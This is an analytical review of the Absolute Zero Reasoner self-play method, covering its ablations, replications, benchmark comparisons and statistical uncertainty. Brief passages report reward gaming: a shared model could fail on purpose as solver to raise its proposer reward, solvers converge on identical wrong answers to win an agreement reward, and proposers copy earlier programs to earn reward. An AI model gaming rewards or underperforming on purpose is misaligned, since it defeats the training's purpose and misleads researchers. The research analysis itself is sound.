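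If the solver fails every time, neither the solver nor the proposer earns a reward. The proposer also earns nothing for trivial problems, so it does best with problems the solver can solve only some of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep earning the same reward.

Both roles also share one set of parameters, so in principle the model could raise its reward as proposer by failing on purpose as solver. The joint objective as written does little to prevent this, because when λ is 1, a problem solved once in eight tries adds as much to the total as one solved every time. The training procedure avoids this by crediting each response only with the reward for its own role. A wrong answer therefore makes similar answers less likely, even if it raised the proposer's reward.

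Sharing parameters between the proposer and solver may still cause interference. In Wingard's replication, accuracy on separate test problems dropped just as the proposer learned the right format. Wingard suspects that learning one role set back the other, though a single short run isn't enough to establish that.

The arithmetic also makes training rewards a poor guide to progress. If the solver's success rate stays at 40% for 200 steps, the solver may be improving as fast as the problems get harder, or neither may be changing. Telling these cases apart requires testing the solver on a fixed set of problems from outside the training loop.

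## Which parts of the design produce the gains?

The researchers ran ablations to find out what the problem types, the past examples and the proposer's training each contribute. They removed one part at a time, trained the model again and compared the test scores. They did this only with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B because their computing power was limited.

*Absolute Zero* gives the scores below. The code average covers three programming benchmarks, the mathematics average covers six, and the overall score is the mean of these two averages.

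| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AZR training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past examples shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Solver trained, proposer only prompted | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Most of the loss is in mathematics. Dropping induction lowers the mathematics score by 5.1 points and the code score by only 1.0, although induction is the problem type closest to ordinary programming. The drop in code may be small partly because the full system gained only 3.2 points there.

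Adding abduction to deduction raises the overall score by half a point, and adding induction raises it by another 3.0 points. The researchers conclude that each type contributes in a "distinct and essential way", but half a point is weak evidence that abduction is essential. Runs with fewer types may also have had less training, since a deduction-only run would use 128 training responses per step instead of 384 unless the researchers made up the difference.

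The past examples seem to make the proposed problems more varied. In the version without them, the proposer got the same fixed prompt for every deduction and abduction problem, and a model that sees the same prompt thousands of times tends to write the same few kinds of program. Showing the proposer six random old problems and asking for something different takes almost no extra compute and adds 3.0 points overall, about twice as much as training the proposer does.

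All of these appear to be single runs, since the paper gives one score per version and no spread. The benchmarks are also small. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year, and the model answers each question once. One more correct AIME answer raises the mathematics average by about 0.56 points, so the 2.4 points that proposer training adds in mathematics are equivalent to four or five more correct AIME answers. The order of the three weakest versions is very weak evidence of which is better.

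### Does the proposer need training?

Without a reward for proposing problems, the system still gains 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full design. The researchers write that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now", though their caption to the same results calls all components essential. Proposer training also takes the most compute, because it requires eight tries at each problem.

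The 1.4 points, however, measure only the effect of removing the proposer's direct reward for writing problems of a useful difficulty, not everything the proposer contributes. In the solver-only version, the proposer still changes as the solver learns, because both roles share one set of parameters. It is also still shown past examples and prompted to write hard problems.

The team behind *CompassPlay* repeated this comparison on the coding version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran the full system three times and the solver-only version once, for 200 steps each:

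| Version | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before AZR training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Full system | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Again, about four fifths of the gain in code came without training the proposer, and so did the whole gain in mathematics. Training the proposer therefore helped only in code here, whereas in the original experiment it helped mostly in mathematics. The benchmarks differ, but the simplest explanation is that the effect is small and partly due to chance.

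A better reward might make the proposer more useful. *CompassPlay*'s own reward favors problems that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. With this reward, the model beat the solver-only run by 3.4 points in code and 2.3 in mathematics. However, this method again requires a few curated problems, though only to guide the training.

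Freezing the proposer lowered scores more consistently in a system with two separate models. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model write mathematics questions from passages of text and another answer them. They tested six small models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. In all six cases, the solver's average score was lower when they trained only the solver than when they trained both models. The drop ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 points and was largest in the largest model.

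Their proposer had more to learn than AZR's because it also wrote the reference answers. In one model, the share of these answers that matched a stronger model's rose from 50% to 59% over 200 steps. AZR gets its reference answers by running Python, so their accuracy doesn't change during training. Also, a frozen proposer that is a separate model can't improve along with the solver, while AZR's can because it shares the solver's weights.

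The AZR researchers suspect that the two roles interfere with each other, which would limit the benefit of training both. *CompassPlay* also kept them in one model, so it doesn't test this idea. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which describes a similar system for optimization problems, argues instead that practice at writing valid problems should carry over to solving them when the roles share parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried both arrangements with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two separate models averaged 38.3, and a single shared model averaged 35.1. This favors the interference theory, although two models also have twice as many parameters.

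Chae and colleagues call the proposer the critical component, but their test of a frozen proposer measured variety in word choice rather than the proposer's importance. In a 3-billion-parameter model, they found that training only the solver preserved more of this variety than the standard method of training both roles. They think updates for two roles reduce variety faster than updates for one.

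### Do other groups get the same gains?

Chae and colleagues used the released code with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the trained models did better than their base models when allowed only a few attempts per problem. The small replication that Wingard describes is weaker evidence because it relied heavily on substitute problems.

The *CompassPlay* runs allow a closer check because they use the same starting model as the original paper and several of the same mathematics benchmarks. MATH500 and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems, and AMC is another American school competition.

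| Benchmark | Original: before → after | *CompassPlay* rerun: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |

The rerun's starting scores are close to the original paper's, but its gains are smaller on all three benchmarks, with no gain on AMC. Shorter training probably explains some of this, since the rerun stopped at 200 steps and the original settings specified 500. The rerun's scores are averages over its last 50 steps. AMC has only 40 questions, so its scores are noisy. The rerun supports the claim that practice on self-written code puzzles improves performance in mathematics, but it gives some reason to doubt that the improvement is usually as large as the original paper reported.

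### The filter on proposed problems

The AZR ablations don't test the checks a program has to pass before the model trains on it, which may matter more than any of the parts they do test. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop, in which a model predicts the outputs of its own Python programs, and varied the filter on programs and the rewards separately. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran without an error and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, the model trained on any proposal the system could parse.

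The model started at about 14% accuracy on separate output-prediction problems. Three combinations of rewards raised this to between 67% and 71% with the filter on. With the filter off, all four combinations ended below 1%, including the one in which Python's output decided every reward. These also look like single runs, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

The unfiltered runs failed even though Python marked the answers, because the proposer had begun to write programs without a single right answer. Their output depended on details such as the order in which Python happened to list a set or how it displayed a decimal number, so the solver's rewards had little to do with its reasoning.

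One of the filtered runs replaced Python's marking of the solver's answers with a reward for agreement. The solver answered each problem 16 times, and an answer got a higher reward when more of the others agreed with it. This run reached 67%, against 71% with Python's marking, so on this task, running the code helped mainly by keeping bad problems out. When Pu and colleagues used the agreement reward without the filter, the solver learned to get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

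The result is fairly reassuring about AZR's imperfect two-run check, since the same check was enough to keep these runs stable, but less so about how much of AZR's gain comes from correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave random marks to every answer in the right format, their 1.7-billion-parameter model still rose from 24.6 to 32.2, compared with 38.3 with real marks. The model may have learned mostly to format its answers correctly. The AZR paper reports no such control.

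### What the researchers tried and dropped

The researchers list several ideas that didn't help, without giving scores. One was a fourth problem type, in which the proposer wrote a program that crashes and the solver had to name the error. Test performance didn't noticeably change, and the extra problems required more computation. Predicting an error requires tracing code line by line, as deduction already does, so the new type may have added more of the same practice.

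The researchers also tried to make problems harder by requiring the proposer, in about half of the deduction and abduction requests, to build its program out of one to three earlier ones. The system threw out programs that didn't use all of them. But the proposer often wrote programs that just returned an earlier program's result, and AZR's reward does nothing to stop this. If the solver got the old problem right a quarter of the time, it will get the copy right about as often, and the proposer earns the same high reward again. The researchers suggest running the code to detect such copies and penalizing them, but they didn't pursue this.

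The bonuses for complexity and variety may have failed because both were already rising without them. For Zhang and colleagues, however, removing the variety bonus lowered the score by 3.6 points. Their proposer worked from a passage of mathematics text and had no access to its earlier questions, so it needed the bonus to avoid repeating itself. In AZR, the past examples in the prompt may prevent repetition.

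That may also be why training showed signs of collapse when sampling favored recent examples. A model that imitates its latest output can drift into writing one kind of program, which then makes up most of the examples it is given. Sampling from all stored problems keeps early ones among those examples.

The quality of the first examples matters less. Seeding the store with LeetCode problems gave only a temporary lead in code, probably because the proposer can add up to 128 new programs at every step, so any starting collection soon becomes a small part of the store. The model seeded this way also scored lower in mathematics, which is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a model learns more from problems it wrote itself. This is possible, but one run with a different seed collection is weak evidence for it.

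Performance dropped when the researchers removed comments and global variables, and their attempt to build on earlier programs failed. Together, these results suggest that making problems harder from outside doesn't reliably make them more useful.

### What changed as training went on

Four measures of the proposed programs rose while the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base model. Two measure complexity, one by scoring how hard the code is to follow and the other by counting its operators and the values they act on. The other two measure variety much as the bonuses did, by counting edits and by scoring how rare an answer is among all past answers.

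The rise in complexity fits Chae and colleagues' finding that later problems were harder to solve. The evidence on variety is weaker. Longer programs take more edits to convert into one another, whether or not their ideas differ. The rarity measure is 1 minus the share of past answers that match, so it rises partly because the number of problems grows. If no two answers were the same, it would still rise from 0.9 after ten problems to 0.999 after a thousand.

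The Absolute Zero paper says the model appears to optimize for complexity and variety even without a bonus for them, though the model is prompted for both and the reward favors hard problems. The paper doesn't plot complexity and variety for the version that trains only the solver, so it isn't clear how much of the trend comes from training the proposer.

The solver's answers also got longer, with the largest increase in abduction, where the model works by trial and error. Induction answers were the longest overall, and in these the model tends to test its program against the visible examples again.

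This checking can go badly wrong without affecting the reward. In one printed answer, the model is solving the induction problem described earlier, whose message reveals the whole sort-and-multiply procedure. The correct sum for [1, 2, 3, 4] is 20, but the model gets 10, decides that the outputs it was given may contain mistakes, and later "corrects" two of them to wrong values. It still submits a correct program.

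Some of the programs that models wrote as induction answers included step-by-step plans in their comments. One program, from the 14-billion-parameter coding model, has seven numbered comments, starting with filtering out the even numbers and ending with returning the modified list. The researchers compare this to ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and note that a much larger model for mathematical proofs does something similar. They describe the behavior as emerging naturally, but numbered comments are also common in the tutorial code used in pretraining, and the researchers don't report how often the model wrote them before AZR training.

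## How does it score against models trained on human-written problems?

*Absolute Zero* compares AZR with ten models of the same size that other groups trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. The version of AZR that started from Qwen's coding model got the highest overall score, 50.4, against 48.6 for the best of the ten. The abstract's claim that AZR is state of the art overall is based on this result. However, the lead comes entirely from coding, and the version that started from the general-purpose Qwen model doesn't lead at all.

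### The nine benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks test programming and six test mathematics. None of them uses AZR's own puzzle format.

| Benchmark | What each question asks for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | A Python function, given its first line and a description | 164 |
| MBPP+ | A short beginner-level Python program, given a description | 378 |
| LiveCodeBench | A program that solves a problem from a coding contest | About 880 |
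| AIME 2024 and 2025 | The answer to a hard school competition problem | 30 each |
| AMC 2023 | The answer to an easier school competition problem | 40 |
| MATH500 | The answer to a high-school mathematics problem | 500 |
| Minerva | The answer to an undergraduate science or mathematics problem | 272 |
| OlympiadBench | The answer to an olympiad-level problem | 675 |

The plus signs mark stricter versions of two older benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. The original MBPP has only three tests per task, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), so a faulty program can easily pass. EvalPlus, the project behind the stricter versions, uses 35 times as many tests for MBPP and 80 times as many for HumanEval.

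LiveCodeBench is harder than either. Its problems come from weekly contests and have recorded release dates, so testers can leave out any that a model may have seen in training (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). The AZR researchers used problems from May 2023 to February 2025. A copy of LiveCodeBench's project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 880 problems for the release that ends in January 2025.

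Minerva is only partly a mathematics test. Its problems come from MIT course materials and include solid-state chemistry and special relativity, according to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The full OlympiadBench has 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, but *AlphaOne* (2025) uses a subset of 675 mathematics problems in English without pictures. The AZR scores are consistent with testing on that subset.

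Each model answered every question once, using greedy decoding, which means it always chose the most probable next token. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that one answer per question is an unreliable measure on sets as small as AIME.

The overall score is again the mean of the code and mathematics averages, so each code benchmark counts for a sixth of the total and each mathematics benchmark for a twelfth.

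### A narrow lead

The table shows the two AZR models, seven of the ten rivals, and Alibaba's finished version of the general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "General" means the base model Qwen2.5-7B. "Coder" and "Math" are the versions Alibaba specialized for coding and math.

| Model | Started from | Curated examples | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-7B | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
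| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-LC2k | Instruct | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| AZR-Base-7B | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 1.15 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Oat-Zero | Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
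| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Math | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The CodeR1 and AceCoder models were trained on programming problems. SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero were trained on mathematics, Open-Reasoner-Zero on mathematics and some science, and PRIME-Zero on mathematics with a smaller share of code. The table leaves out three other AceCoder models, the best of which scored 47.9 overall.

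AZR-Coder-7B led by 1.8 points overall but by only 0.3 in code. Two more wrong answers on HumanEval+ would have erased the lead in code. CodeR1-12k did clearly better on MBPP+ (73.5 against 69.6), while AZR-Coder-7B did better on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench.

In mathematics, AZR-Coder-7B scores below three of the four models that trained mainly on mathematics, and 6.7 points below PRIME-Zero. Its largest deficit against Open-Reasoner-Zero is on MATH500, where it scored 72.6 against 81.8. SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero were among the rivals with an advantage on that benchmark, because they trained on problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. On Minerva, AZR-Base-7B had the highest score in the comparison, 38.2, but led by only one question.

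The lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero also depends on how the researchers calculated the overall score. They gave math and code equal weight, which is defensible but favors a model whose strength is in code. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, AZR-Coder-7B would average 46.6 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 46.3.

AZR-Base-7B scored lower overall than four of the ten rivals, but it matched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on these nine benchmarks with no curated examples. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the same base on about a million worked examples, plus 150,000 for reinforcement learning. An Instruct model also has to hold conversations and follow varied instructions, which these benchmarks don't measure.

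"State of the art" in the paper's abstract refers to small models trained in this way as of spring 2025, and leading models now score far higher. The *LiveCodeBench* page of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.5% on a newer version of that benchmark as of September 2026. The company's *AIME* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.1% as of April 2026. Vals AI has stopped running both benchmarks on new models because the top scores leave little room for improvement.

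### What happens from the same starting model?

The main table mixes four kinds of starting model, so it can't show how much of a score comes from the training. Some of the models started from the same place, however, and their gains are easier to compare:

| Started from | Training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 | +11.0 | +6.5 |
| General | AZR | +3.2 | +10.9 | +7.0 |
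| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero | +3.6 | +14.1 | +8.8 |
| Coder | AceCoder, learned reward | +0.7 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| Coder | AceCoder, rule-based reward | +3.4 | +4.6 | +4.1 |
| Coder | AZR | +5.0 | +15.2 | +10.2 |

When trained from the same general model, AZR scored slightly higher than a model trained on 8,500 curated mathematics problems, but 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on 57,000 problems. AZR-Coder-7B leads the full table, also by 1.8 points.

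AZR easily outscored the two rivals trained from the same coder model, but both had trained only on programming problems, and most of AZR's advantage over them is in mathematics. The comparison includes no version of the coder model trained on curated mathematics problems. Such a model might have beaten AZR-Coder-7B, since training on Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems raised the general model's mathematics score by 14.1 points.

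The AZR researchers say they also trained for more steps than is typical in the zero setting. They didn't run the rival methods for the same number of steps, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

### From code puzzles to mathematics

AZR raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coder model, without giving either model any mathematics problems. *Absolute Zero* reports that the six rivals trained on curated code gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

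That average makes the contrast look larger than it is. Four of the six comparison models started from Instruct models, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 37.0 in mathematics, and the four averaged about a point below that. They had much less room to improve than a base model that starts at 23.9. The two AceCoder models that started from the coder base gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. It is therefore fairer to compare Absolute Zero Reasoner's gain of 15.2 points with their gain of about 4, which is still a large difference.

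The kind of practice may explain some of the difference in mathematics scores. AceCoder's models practiced writing programs, while in two of AZR's three problem types the model has to work out a particular value step by step in text, which is closer to what a mathematics problem requires. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because AZR's mathematics score also fell when the researchers removed induction, the type in which the model writes a program.

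The comparison with SimpleRL-Zoo is harder to explain. Starting from the same general model, SimpleRL-Zoo gained 11.0 points in mathematics by practicing on mathematics, and AZR gained 10.9 by practicing on Python puzzles. Careful step-by-step work may carry over between the two subjects about as well as the researchers hope. It's also possible that almost any practice with automatic checking could produce a large part of the gain on these benchmarks, in which case the subject of the problems matters less than it seems.

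The researchers report a weaker effect in the other direction, with mathematics training raising code scores by 2.0 points on average. That average matches their scores only if it covers just Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero. PRIME-Zero scored 7.8 points lower on code than the Math model it started from, and including it would make the average slightly negative. The researchers may have left it out deliberately because it also trained on code, but its result shows that this kind of training can damage other skills.

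AZR also helped the coder model more than the general one. The coder model started 3.6 points lower in mathematics and finished 0.7 points higher. The researchers conclude that coding skill helps a model gain more from AZR. In their separate scores for the 14-billion-parameter models, the coder version also went from about 8 points behind in mathematics to about 1 point ahead. The final differences are small, so the safest conclusion is that the coder models caught up.

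### Do larger models gain more?

The researchers also trained coder models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, a general model with 14 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. They reported only individual benchmark scores for the 14-billion-parameter general model, so its averages below are calculated from those scores.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
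| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | +3.2 |

One table in the preprint lists the gains of the two larger coder models as 10.5 and 13.5 points. These are misprints for 10.2 and 13.2, the figures given in the text and by the averages in the same table. AZR-Coder-7B's gain on MATH500 is also misprinted in the main table, as 22.6 points. Its score rose from 54.0 to 72.6, a gain of 18.6.

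The researchers conclude that bigger models gain more from AZR, and the overall gains of the three coder models do rise with size. Their gains in code, however, are 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the overall rise comes entirely from mathematics. It also depends heavily on the largest model's starting score.

Before training, the 14-billion-parameter coder model got none of the 60 AIME questions right and scored 10.7 on Minerva, where the 3-billion-parameter version scored 18.4. The larger model probably had at least as much ability in science and mathematics as the smaller one, which is about a fifth of its size, but scored low for other reasons, such as failing to give its answer in the expected form. If so, AZR recovered a good deal of ability that the model already had, and the gain in scores overstates the actual improvement.

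The general models give less support for the trend. Doubling their size raised the overall gain from 7.0 to 8.0 points, and the larger general model still scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter coder model after training. For AZR, starting from a coding model helped about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

Small models may stop improving earlier in AZR's training than larger ones. This pattern appeared on two tests that closely resemble the training. CruxEval asks a model to predict the output of a short Python function or to find an input that produces a given output, which are almost exactly AZR's deduction and abduction problems. One part of LiveCodeBench also asks for outputs. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving on these tests after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off. However, the researchers trained only one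 model of that size.

### Llama gained more from curated problems

Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker than the Qwen models, with an overall score of 16.0. AZR raised this to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo's training on curated mathematics raised it to 20.5. SimpleRL-Zoo scored higher in both code (33.7 against 31.6) and mathematics (7.2 against 6.8).

Results on individual benchmarks are more mixed. Llama scored 22.2 on MATH500 when trained with SimpleRL-Zoo and 13.2 when trained with AZR, but the AZR version did better on Minerva, with 14.0 against 8.8. AZR training also lowered Llama's MBPP+ score from 53.7 to 50.8.

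The researchers explain the small gain by saying that stronger starting models tend to improve more. This makes sense for AZR in particular, because a weak model has to learn from its own problems, and Llama may have written poor ones. But Llama also gained little from SimpleRL-Zoo's problems, which were good from the first step, so much of the difference between Llama and Qwen probably has nothing to do with who writes the problems.

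### Lower scores on HumanEval+

AZR made both general Qwen models worse at HumanEval+, one of the simplest programming benchmarks in the set. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 73.2 to 71.3, solving three fewer problems. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0 to 70.7, solving twelve fewer. All three coder models improved by 3.0 to 4.2 points.

The average code scores hide these losses because the general models improved so much on LiveCodeBench, where the larger one's score rose from 21.7 to 35.2. The researchers don't explain the odd result that these models got better at contest problems but worse at completing simple functions. One guess is that AZR's training got them used to its own format, in which every function is called f and the model reasons at length before answering. This may have interfered with completing a function from its description. The coder models had seen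 far more code and may have been harder to disrupt.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this kind of loss. SimpleRL-Zoo left the 7-billion-parameter general model's HumanEval+ score unchanged at 73.2, and Open-Reasoner-Zero raised it to 80.5, even though both trained the model mainly on mathematics.

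## Do the higher scores mean the model reasons better?

AZR's gains over its own starting models are much too large to be luck, but its 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero could easily be. It is harder to tell how much of the gains comes from better reasoning. A model's score can also rise because it has learned to put its answers in the proper form, or because training brings out solutions it memorized from the web. Even a real improvement may only mean that the model more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time.

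### Could the lead be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that people could have asked. If a model can answer a share p of such questions and the benchmark has n of them, its score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

AZR-Coder-7B solved 6 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. With p at 0.2 and n at 30, the standard error is 0.073, or 7.3 points. A single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. The same calculation for all nine benchmarks gives:

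| Benchmark | Questions | AZR-Coder-7B's score | Standard error | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 83.5 | 2.9 | 1/6 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 69.6 | 2.4 | 1/6 |
| LiveCodeBench | About 880 | 31.7 | 1.6 | 1/6 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 7.3 | 1/12 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1/12 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 1/12 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 72.6 | 2.0 | 1/12 |
| Minerva | 272 | 36.4 | 2.9 | 1/12 |
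| OlympiadBench | 675 | 38.2 | 1.9 | 1/12 |

The overall score has a standard error of about 1.25 points, calculated by multiplying each benchmark's standard error by its weight, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. The AIME and AMC sets have only a quarter of the weight, but they account for nearly two thirds of the variance.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's overall score has about the same standard error, so the difference between the two models has a standard error of about 1.8 points, as large as the lead. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 31% of the time.

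That figure was calculated as if the two sets of results were independent, which overstates the uncertainty. Both models answered the same questions and probably failed many of the same hard ones. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1.3 points, and a gap of this size would appear by chance about 15% of the time. That is still only weak evidence that AZR-Coder-7B is the better model.

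AZR training raised the coder model's overall score by 10.2 points, about six standard errors, and the general model's by 7.0 points, about four standard errors. These gains are too large for chance in the choice of questions to explain.

The calculation leaves out variation between training runs and between testing conditions. The researchers appear to have trained each model only once, and a second run might have ended a point or two higher or lower. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets this small. The AZR researchers avoided this randomness by using greedy decoding, but other sources of variation remain. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware,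 one model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between clusters.

### Did the starting models score too low?

The gain from training looks too large if the base model's score is too low. A base model may work out the right answer and then fail to put it where the grading program looks for it, or keep writing until it reaches the length limit. Reinforcement learning soon corrects these habits, because a badly presented answer gets no reward.

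Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with Alibaba's official figures or with results from the standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most, the starting scores were far too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Better prompts and settings could then have produced the same improvement without training.

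One weakness of this comparison is that the trained model's score and the starting model's score came from different testing procedures. The better procedure might have raised both scores if it had been used on both models. Measuring how much training added would require testing both models the same way.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH500 when the questions were put in Qwen's official chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The models had not seen such a template in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Math model by reinforcement learning, most of its apparent gain on MATH500 only brought it up to the score it could already get without the template.

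The starting scores in *Absolute Zero* are fairly close to those from the standardized tests. The table compares average mathematics scores over the same six benchmarks, with the second column calculated from the individual scores Hochlehnert and colleagues published.

| Model | Average in *Absolute Zero* | Average in standardized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 37.2 |
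| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.6 | 43.0 |

The general model that AZR started from scored slightly higher in the AZR paper than in the standardized tests, so by this measure the researchers didn't understate its ability. Both teams could still have used a prompt that doesn't suit a base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, however, scored 1.4 points higher in mathematics when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it than it did in the AZR paper. With the higher mathematics average, its overall score would be 49.3, and AZR-Coder-7B's headline lead would shrink to 1.1 points.

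The standardized tests didn't include the coder models, whose starting scores are more suspicious. The 14-billion-parameter coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the model half its size, probably because it gave many of its answers in the wrong format.

A rough correction is to assume that each coder model really started at the same score as the general model of its size, which was 27.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one. AZR's overall gain would then be 8.3 points instead of 10.2 for the smaller coder model, and 9.0 instead of 13.2 for the larger. Both gains are still large, but the difference between them shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.7.

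Only a control run could show how much of the higher scores came from learning the answer format and how much from learning to reason. The AZR researchers could have given random rewards to properly formatted answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, or put a few worked examples of the expected format in the base model's prompt.

### Are the gains peculiar to Qwen?

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Chandak and colleagues quote MATH500 gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.6 with rewards for matching a wrong label, not much less than the 28.8 with correct rewards. The spurious rewards mostly failed on Llama and on OLMo 2, another family of open models.

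Part of these gains may come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues started with a model that scored about 49% on MATH500 in their tests, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. Even if the higher figure is right, Shao and colleagues' result makes it harder to credit a Qwen model's improvement to the training method, and five of the six models in the AZR experiments were Qwen models.

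Random rewards can affect training even though their pushes up and down should cancel out. One explanation is the clipping rule, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several training algorithms on a choice between two equally good actions. REINFORCE, the classic method, behaved as expected, but GRPO shifted the model toward whichever action it had favored at the start.

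Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that the model assigns a probability of 85%, with a clipping limit of 20%. The lower limit is then 68% and the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. If random updates carry the token's probability below 68%, later updates tend to pull it back up, but there is no matching downward pull because the probability can't exceed the upper limit. A token that starts at 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, so the upward and downward pulls roughly balance. Random rewards can therefore make a model even more likely to write what it was already likely to write, which helps if that is correct.

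*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is, and that the model learns nothing from the rewards themselves.

Researchers still disagree about why Qwen in particular should benefit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations:

- Qwen's Math model has a useful habit of reasoning in code, and clipping strengthens it.
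- The model saw the test questions in pretraining, and training helps it recall the answers.
- The effect depends on how strong a model is, since the clipping bias is too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

The review treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The first explanation would matter most for AZR, because AZR clips its updates in the same way and trains the model to trace code. If Qwen solves mathematics problems better when it reasons in code, training on Python puzzles could strengthen that tendency without teaching the model any new mathematics. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the mathematics scores rose so much more than the code scores.

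In the ablations, dropping some of the problem types lowered AZR's scores, which is some evidence that the kind of practice matters. Even so, deduction problems alone produced half of the full gain.

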